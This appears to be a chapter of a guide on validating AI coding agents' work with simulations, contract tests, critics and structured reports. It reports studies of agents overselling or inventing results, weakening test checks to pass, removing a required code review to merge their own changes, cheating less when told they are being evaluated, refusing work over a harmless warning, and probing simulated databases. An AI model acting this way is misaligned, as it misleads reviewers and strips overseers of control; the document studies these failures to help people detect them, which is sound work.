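*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) combines recordings with contract tests on a fairly large scale. The researchers wanted to test agents on office work without the risk of deleting real email, so they built simulations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. Each is a separate program with its own database, which the researchers can save before a task and restore afterwards.

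They ran a script on a real account for each service and saved a total of 169 pairs of requests and replies. They compared the simulated replies with the real ones at every level of detail, including which fields were present, what type of value each held and what else changed after an edit. They turned the comparisons into 328 automated tests and kept a list of which functions had a recording and a test. One command repeats the whole process.

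The comparison exposed 11 classes of bug, which the researchers fixed before testing any agents. The table describes seven of them, with examples of how each could affect a program like the invoicing one.

| Fault in the simulation | A program that could pass there and fail in use |
|---|---|
| Returns a whole record after an edit, when the real service returns a few fields | It reads the customer's address from the reply to an update |
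| Returns an empty field that the real service leaves out | It crashes when the field is missing |
| Represents an empty list differently | It fails on the first customer with no invoices |
| Gives full details in a list, when the real service gives a summary | It reads amounts from the list without fetching each invoice |
| Lacks items that every real account contains | It creates a default folder and gets an error because one exists |
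| Gets the side effects of an edit wrong | It expects a cancelled invoice to stay in the unpaid list |
| Stores a value that the real service recalculates | It never has to handle a total that changes after a refund |

The first fault in the table was the most common. It and several of the others give the program more information than it would get in use. Such faults are likely to cause false passes, and a developer may never notice them because nothing fails.

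The researchers also logged 65 quirks of the real interfaces. Google Docs had the most, 16, although its interface has only three functions, while Gmail had 12 across 62 simulated functions. The size of an interface is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to simulate.

### What the comparison could not catch

The simulations covered 189 of the 248 functions in the five interfaces, and even this process left some of those 189 unchecked. Each recording captures one call, and Gmail had only 33 recordings for its 62 simulated functions, so at least 29 of them had no real reply to compare with. Calendar also had too few recordings, which brings the total to at least 36.

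The automated tests also compare the structure of the replies, not every value in them. A payment simulator that returned 50 instead of 5000 would pass these tests, because both are whole numbers. To catch this error, a firm has to compare the amounts explicitly.

Li and colleagues knowingly left two differences between the simulation and the real system. The simulated calendar always includes some fields that the real one sometimes omits, which they judged harmless because no grader in the benchmark uses those fields. The simulation also puts comments on documents at a different address from Google's, which they accepted to keep the Docs service simple. Leaving these differences is reasonable for comparing agents with one another, but not for accepting a program that has to work with Google, because a program written for the simulated address would fail on the real service.

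Other differences arose because the services were simulated. The interface displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled". In one harness, GPT-5.4 refused to do the work because of this warning in 39 runs across 21 tasks, but in another it saw the warning and carried on. Agents also looked for the databases behind the simulated services. A user of the real Gmail could never reach its databases, and file permissions kept the agents out of the simulated ones in all 7,224 runs.

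The simulations have no rate limits, no realistic delays and no other users editing at the same time. The agents never did the same tasks on live accounts, so the study doesn't measure the simulation gap. It shows that comparing a simulator with the real service finds faults its builders had missed, and that the comparison has to continue. The researchers made or refreshed all the recordings within two weeks of the agents' runs.

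### Faults to expect when an agent writes the simulation

Agents can write mocks and simulations much faster than people can, so a firm will probably ask an agent to build its simulator. Ning and colleagues compared agents' mocks with the developers' versions and found several faults to look for, even in tests that ran successfully.

One fault was a missing mock. In a test for click, a Python library for command-line programs, the agent mocked one dependency but not another, so the test ran real code that the developers had meant to isolate. In the invoicing program, the same mistake could send a charge to the payment company during a quick test.

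In another case, the agent created a mock with stubs (preset responses) for two calls, but not for a third that the developers had specified. Many mocking tools return an empty or meaningless value when a stub is missing, and the program may keep running.

Agents also wrote stubs that gave one answer where several were needed. In a test for Apollo, a system that manages software settings, the developers' stub returned "false" by default and "true" for one combination of inputs, but the agent's stub always returned "true". A payment simulator with this fault would accept every card, including the one it should decline.

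Agents also weakened or left out checks on how the program calls a component. One developer's test required exactly two calls to a database function. The agent first wrote a check for exactly one call, which failed, and then changed it to "at least one", which passed. The new check would not detect an extra third call, which in a payment program may charge the customer twice.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers put deliberate faults into the programs, such as a repeated call or a changed argument. They kept only faults that the developers' checks on calls had caught. The agents' passing tests caught 60% to 71% of these faults in Java and 70% to 90% in Python, depending on the agent. Raising the time limit from five minutes to ten let more of the tests pass but did not bring the mocks closer to the developers' versions.

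These figures measure agreement with a reference test, not with the real component, so the firm should give the agent recorded replies to work from and use contract tests to judge the simulator the agent builds.

### Robots and the reality gap

In robotics, the reality gap is the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and on hardware. A simulator calculates how objects move and touch, but it simplifies friction, flexible materials and the tiny movements on contact. Real motors respond late, joints wear, and glare and dirt degrade camera images. Small errors also grow, because each movement determines what the robot sees next.

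Suppose an agent writes a policy, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements, for plugging a cable into a socket. If the simulated cable always has the same stiffness, the policy may work only for that stiffness. Randomised simulation, or domain randomisation, tries to prevent this:

1. Engineers list the properties they can't measure exactly, such as friction, weight, motor delay and lighting.
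2. They set a range for each, based on measurements of the hardware where possible.
3. The simulator draws new values for every attempt.
4. The engineers keep a policy only if it succeeds across the ranges, and look at where its failures cluster.

If the real robot falls within those ranges, the policy has a good chance of working on it. Ranges that are too narrow exclude the robot, while very wide ones can produce a slow, overcautious policy. Randomisation can't add an effect that the simulator lacks. If the simulated cable never snags on the table edge, the policy won't learn to free it, whatever friction values are used.

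Hardware trials are therefore necessary, but their small number limits what they can establish. In a hypothetical example, the policy succeeds in 95 of 100 simulated attempts and 14 of 20 attempts on the robot. The gap is 25 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the hardware success rate alone runs from about 48% to 85%.

The engineers can learn more by repeating the 20 hardware attempts in the simulator from the same starting positions. If the real robot fails in six positions where the simulated one succeeds, they can examine those six for a cause, such as a slower motor. They then correct the simulator and check whether it reproduces the failures. They need new hardware attempts for the final test, because they have fitted the simulator to the old ones.

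If the engineers only need to choose between policies, they can run several of them in both the simulator and the real system and check that the rankings match.

### Staged trials

A firm can move an agent from simulation to normal use through several settings that each add a real element. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe such settings in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* for agents that act on business systems and physical equipment. They warn that an agent may perform well in a purely digital test but poorly once real timing, physical behavior or people are involved. Their travel and factory cases are designs for experiments, so they don't show how often this happens.

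For an agent that adjusts the temperature of an industrial boiler, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the agent's commands do | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Change a simulated boiler | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Replay | Nothing; engineers compare them with operators' past decisions | How the boiler would have responded |
| Shadow mode | Nothing; the agent receives live readings while operators stay in control | How the boiler would respond |
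| Hardware in the loop | Go to the real controller, which is connected to a simulated boiler | The heat, pressure and wear of the real boiler |
| Supervised field trial | Change the real boiler within narrow limits, with an operator ready to stop it | Rare faults and long-term effects |

Shadow mode is easy to overrate because the agent never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. If the agent would have lowered the temperature but the operator raised it, the next reading reflects the operator's choice. A long period of agreement with operators is good evidence that the agent performs well in ordinary conditions, but very little evidence of how well it performs when it disagrees with them.

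If a test needs an operator to approve a command, the firm can fill that role with a person, a recording of past approvals, a fixed rule or another AI agent. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulated person who always cooperates makes the agent look more reliable than it is. They recommend comparing different versions of the simulated person when the result depends on that person's behavior. They also ask testers to record what changed between settings, so that nobody mistakes an easier test for a better agent.

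### A release rule

Before relying on a simulation, a firm should decide which differences from the real system it will tolerate, when it will compare the two again, and which claims the simulation can't support.

A difference between the simulator and the real system is tolerable if it can't change the result of the check. The firm can often test this by altering the simulator, such as by adding a three-second delay to every reply or refusing one request in ten, and rerunning the program. If the invoicing program still charges each customer once, the missing delays and refusals probably don't matter for that claim. If the result changes, the firm has to simulate that behavior accurately or test it on the real system. It should not tolerate any difference in amounts, identities, permissions or safety limits, or in whether an action happens once or twice.

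Cheap contract tests can run every night. The firm should also make new recordings before each major release and compare again whenever:

- the owner announces a change to the service;
- the program starts making a new kind of request;
- a live failure occurs that the simulator did not predict;
- somebody replaces a part of the robot or plant, or moves it to a new site.

Physical equipment also needs a regular date for this, because wear changes it without any announcement.

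Some claims need a supervised live trial however good the simulation is.

| System | What a simulation can support | What still needs a supervised live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | The program handles refusals and lost connections correctly | The live account takes the right amount from a real card |
| Patient records | The program reads every record format and rejects invalid entries | It finds the right patient in the hospital's own system, with a clinician checking before anyone acts on the result |
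| Industrial plant | The control program stays within its limits in the simulated faults | The plant responds as expected, and the emergency stop works |
| Robot | The policy copes with the simulated range of conditions | Its success rate on the hardware, at the site where it will work |

The number of trials needed depends on the claim being tested. One live charge can show that the payment company accepts the program's key and reads its amounts correctly, because those facts will be the same next time. A robot needs more trials because it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Even if it never fails during testing, engineers need 59 attempts to be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time, and 299 to be equally confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

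The program is ready for release only when every required claim has passed the right kind of check and the latest contract tests found no unacceptable difference between the simulation and the real system.

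## Reviewing the work and the agent's report before accepting it

The reviewer of the invoicing program should read the agent's report before the code, because the report affects what they check next. If the agent writes "I tested charges with a mock and have not tried the payment company's sandbox", the reviewer knows which check is missing and can run it. If the agent writes "Payments work" after the same test, the reviewer may check nothing further and release a program that charges 50 cents for a 50-dollar invoice.

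If an agent tests its code against a mock and doesn't disclose this, its report misleads the reader, whatever the agent intended. When the agent does disclose it, the same mock is a limitation of the work. The agent also has to state specifically what the mock left untested. If the refund code has never contacted the payment company, the agent has to say so, and "Let me know if you hit any issues" is not enough.

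### How often reports claim too much

In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 coding sessions from real work. Some came from their own organization and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions recorded by open-source developers. The researchers looked for "overselling", where someone who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than the agent's own records showed. It took three forms:

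- The agent was certain without grounds, for example reporting that a test had passed without reading its output.
- The agent left out an error that it had seen.
- The agent reported something that never happened, such as ticking a box for tests it had not run.

They also looked for "monitor evasion", where an agent weakened a check or review of its work without the user's permission. Claude Opus 5 judged every session against written criteria. A case was severe if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. When Claude Opus 5 called a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best argument against that verdict and then decided whether to uphold it. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

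In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up an answer each time, in effect simulating the user. It saved these answers as the user's decisions and presented a summary of them. The user found out only when reading the summary, and asked where the answers had come from.

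A milder case is probably harder to catch. An agent added a link on a web page that only logged-in users could see. It listed the link under "Verified working" with several features it had properly tested, but it had never seen the link on the page. A reader who spot-checked one of the other items would have had no reason to doubt the link.

These rates leave out milder cases, and probably some severe ones too. The researchers found omissions hard to detect because the judge had to search a whole session for something that wasn't there. One user also heavily affects the rate for monitor evasion, since that user's sessions contained almost half of the severe cases.

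Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a broader measure in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. In 20,574 sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported the state of its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640, so at most 18% of the sessions contained such an episode. More than a quarter of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, so the two studies are not independent.

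Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share involving an inaccurate report rose. The rise may reflect a change in the mix of sessions rather than less honest agents, because misreporting was more common in command-line sessions than in code editors, and command-line sessions made up more of the later data. Within each type of session, the rise was not statistically significant.

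Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that a developer noticed and complained about, so a mock that nobody discovered would not appear in their data. They also found that agents rarely corrected themselves. Only 1,504 episodes had a resolution visible in the session, and the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of those and unprompted in 2.99%.

### Honesty tests on newer models

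In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to summarize a coding session in which tests failed and features were left unfinished. Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a document describing the company's tests of the model. According to that review, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

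This is a large improvement on a task very close to writing a final report. But every test session contained failures, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary report is false. A model summarizing a finished session may also behave differently from one reporting on its own work.

A clear report is easier to check, but it can still be wrong. Testers found that Claude Fable 5.2 communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside tester describes running the model on tasks that offered a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate.

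At first, even that 10% looked like a mistake by the automatic grader, because Fable 5.2's explanations of the flagged solutions seemed honest. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code in ways that changed what the solutions did. After a few days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. This is a reason for reviewers to check the code and the test output before accepting a convincing explanation.

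Test results may also not carry over to normal work. On one of peralice's tasks, adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. A firm therefore still needs its own checks, even if a model did well in its developer's honesty tests.

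### A form for the report

A free-form report lets an agent put tested and untested work under one heading. A form with a row for each claim makes this harder. In each row, the agent enters the command it ran, the target it ran the command against, and the raw result. It should label the target with one of a few fixed terms: real, local copy, test account, simulation, mock or nothing. If the agent could not check a claim against the real system, it writes "unverified" and the reason.

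For the invoicing program, the completed form might look like this (the results are invented):

| Claim | Command | Ran against | Raw result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax matches 30 old invoices that an accountant checked | `pytest tests/tax` | Real | 30 passed |
| The database rejects a second payment with the same reference number | `pytest tests/database` | Local copy | 12 passed |
| A 19.99-dollar invoice leads to a charge of 1999 cents | `./check-live 19.99 usd` | Test account | Owed 1999, recorded 1999, succeeded |
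| The invoice stays unpaid if the card is declined | `pytest tests/declined` | Mock | 8 passed; unverified with the payment company |
| A refund returns the full amount | `pytest tests/refunds` | Mock | 4 passed; unverified with the payment company |
| The customer receives the invoice by email | `pytest tests/email` | Mock | 5 passed; unverified, no mail account |
| The live account accepts a charge | None | Nothing | Unverified, no live key |

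An agent with the same results could have written, "All 59 tests pass, and charges, refunds and emails are working." The tests did pass, but the agent tested refunds and emails only with mocks, so saying that those two are working goes beyond the evidence.

The agent should copy the result from the program's output, because a paraphrase can turn "40 passed, 6 skipped" into "all tests pass". One agent in the study of 8,600 sessions reported "All 256 tests pass" and added that 8 others had been left out. Both numbers matched its output, so a reviewer could check the report in seconds.

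An agent can also invent entries in a form, just as some agents ticked boxes for tests they had never run. The harness should therefore fill in the last three columns from its own log where it can, leaving the agent to write the claims. It can also add the payment company's ID for the charge, so the reviewer can look up the charge, and a fingerprint of the tested code, which shows whether the agent edited the program afterwards.

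The firm also has to accept "unverified" as an entry. If it automatically rejects every form containing the word, the easiest way for an agent to get its work accepted is to leave the word out.

### Comparing ways to prompt a check

A firm can also have the agent's work checked before a person sees it. Zhang and colleagues ran their comparison of 17 methods with seven coding models, on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Each model was due to attempt each task three times per method. The methods differed mainly in when they intervened and who did the checking:

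- Initial instructions told the agent at the start to run its finished work and read the output.
- Reminders gave the agent similar advice after it had edited a file.
- Completion gates stopped the agent when it tried to finish. Some asked it to check its work, and others simply told it that the task was not complete.
- A critic, which was a separate model, tested the work and sent its findings back to the agent.

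The table shows the range of average results for each group. Gains are in percentage points, and costs are multiples of the cost without any of these methods.

| Method | Terminal-Bench: gain | Terminal-Bench: cost | SWE-bench: gain | SWE-bench: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 versions) | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90 to 1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
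| Gates that asked for a check (5) | 0.7 to 4.8 | 1.13 for the best | −0.5 to 4.1 | 1.20 for the best |
| Gates that rejected the work (3) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
| Separate critic (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

Reminders often raised the success rate while lowering the cost. Gates that rejected the work helped on both benchmarks but were expensive, because the agent resumed work without being told what was wrong. A critic gives the agent a specific fault to fix. The critic was also cheap because it ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less per token than six of the seven coding models.

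The differences between the four critics are less reliable. The critic with the largest gain on Terminal-Bench had the smallest gain on SWE-bench. Results also varied by model. On SWE-bench, the same critic raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's success rate by 16.1 points and lowered GLM-5.2's by 3.4. A firm should try a critic with its own agent before relying on these averages.

With the best critic, the agents solved only 64.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 55.1%. Many failures remained after review, so a critic's approval is not enough reason to accept the work.

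### What the critic does

The critic starts with no memory of the agent's work. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the four versions it also receives the record of the agent's session. It can run programs on the agent's machine but must not alter the work. Its instructions are to list the task's requirements, test each one, and then give a verdict based only on what it observed.

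For the second step, the instructions tell the critic to test the work through the "REAL surface" its users will use, such as a command, a web address or a screen, and not just call the agent's internal functions. The critic must also work out the expected answer from the task. For the invoicing program, it would create an invoice and run the same command a clerk would. It would then look up the charge in the payment company's records and compare it with the amount it calculated from the invoice and the payment company's documentation.

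The instructions also warn the critic against two ways of wrongly approving work. One is accepting a proxy check, such as whether a program runs without an error, when the program gives the wrong result. The other is making the same mistake as the agent. If a missing tool, service or password prevents the decisive test, the critic must report the requirement as "unverified" and explain why.

In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to rewrite a banking-style program from COBOL in Python. Its version passed the agent's own tests of valid and invalid transactions. A critic then tried a payment larger than the account balance. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the original leaves out, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the benchmark's tests. In a run without a critic, the same model reported success after its own comparisons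 but failed the benchmark's tests.

It is hard to say how much the instruction about the "real surface" contributed. Two of the completion gates used almost the same words, but they changed the success rate by only +2.6 and +4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and −0.5 and +1.5 points on SWE-bench. A separate checker therefore seems to matter more than the wording. The critic was also always a different model from the agent and did extra work, and either difference could explain part of the gain.

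A third set of tasks gives more direct evidence. Agents built 18 visual or interactive products, such as games and data explorers, and human raters compared versions made with and without a critic, not knowing which was which. When critics saw only the changes, the net preference for versions made with a critic (the share of comparisons won minus the share lost) was 21.2 points, and requiring those critics to look at the product on screen raised it to 23.8. For critics that also read the agent's session, the same requirement raised it from 13.2 to 21.6. Looking at what the user will see seems to help, especially when the critic has also read the agent's account of its work.

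The researchers recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default, because the full record cost more and did not consistently improve results. A firm checking for stand-ins still has a reason to include the command log, since it may be the only place that shows a failed installation followed by a new package.

### What a critic cannot check

Zhang and colleagues did not count mocks or fabricated dependencies, so the gain of 5.9 to 9.5 points in completed tasks doesn't show that critics find them. The critic may have helped mostly with ordinary bugs, like the one with the minus sign.

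The critic also worked on the same machine as the agent, so if that machine can't connect to the payment company, the critic can't either. The right verdict is then "unverified", but the study doesn't report how often critics gave it when they should have. If the agent has installed a fake payment library, the critic can run the same command a clerk would and still get a reply from the fake. A firm can avoid this by running the critic on a clean machine, as in the final check.

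In the standard version, after a critic objected, the harness accepted the agent's next submission without another review, so anything the agent broke while fixing the fault could go unnoticed. With one of the four critics, the agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench was 62.7% after one round of review, 65.6% with up to two and 66.1% with up to four, so most of the benefit of repeated reviews came from the second round. Four critics working separately in a single round reached 65.8%, at 19% lower total cost than four rounds.

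A critic can also find a fault too late. In one run, the critic correctly reported that a program did not finish cleaning up after a user cancelled it, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before fixing the problem. The harness should reserve time for repairs.

### When to accept, return or escalate

The agent must not be able to approve its own work. In one severe case of monitor evasion, a project required a reviewer to approve changes before they could be merged into the main version of the code. The agent removed the requirement, merged its changes and then restored it. The changes then went to a running system automatically. The agent's account should therefore not have permission to change approval rules or release the program.

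With that in place, the reviewer can follow these steps:

1. Before reading the report, list the claims that must be true for the program to be useful. Otherwise, it is easy to check only what the agent chose to mention.
2. Find each claim in the form, and note any that are missing.
3. Compare each row with the command log. The command should be there, its output should match, and it should have run after the last edit.
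4. Search the code and the log for stand-ins that the form doesn't mention.
5. Have a critic or verifier test the required claims on a clean machine, and look up at least one result in the real component's own records.
6. Decide on each claim, using the table below. Accept the program only when every required claim is acceptable.

In the table, "return" means sending the work back to the agent. "Escalate" means passing the decision to a person who can provide access, run a live check or take responsibility for the risk.

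| What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The right kind of check passed after the last edit, and the log agrees | Accept |
| The agent disclosed a mock, and the claim is only about how the program reacts | Accept |
| A required claim is missing or its check failed | Return |
| The agent used a mock although it had access to a test account | Return, and name the check to run |
| The form contradicts the log, or a stand-in is undisclosed | Return, and rerun every check without the agent |
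| The claim is unverified because the agent lacked access | Escalate to someone who can provide access or run the check |
| Nobody can check the claim before release | Escalate to the person responsible for the program, who accepts the risk in writing or delays the release |
| The agent disabled a test, a review or another safeguard without permission | Escalate, and check what else it changed |
| The same claim has failed after two returns | Escalate |

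One false row in the form is a reason to rerun every check. Even if the agent made an honest mistake, the reviewer can no longer rely on the form to decide which checks to skip. The limit of two returns is a judgment, not a research finding. Each time the reviewer returns the work, the agent can fix the program, but it might instead find a weaker check that passes.

When returning work, the reviewer should name the claim and the evidence it lacks. A request to "test more thoroughly" may only lead to more tests with the same mock. For the refund, the reviewer could write, "You tested refunds with a mock. Refund a charge in the test account, then give me the refund's ID and the amount in the company's records."

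In the example form, the reviewer can accept the tax and database rows once the log confirms them, and the $19.99 charge after finding it in the payment company's records. The reviewer can also accept the declined-card row, because its claim is about how the firm's own program responds. The reviewer sends the refund row back to the agent, which had a test account but didn't use it. A person at the firm checks the last two rows by sending one invoice to the firm's own mailbox and making one supervised charge to the firm's own card. If the agent changes the charging code while fixing the refund, it has to repeat the $19.99 check before the live charge.
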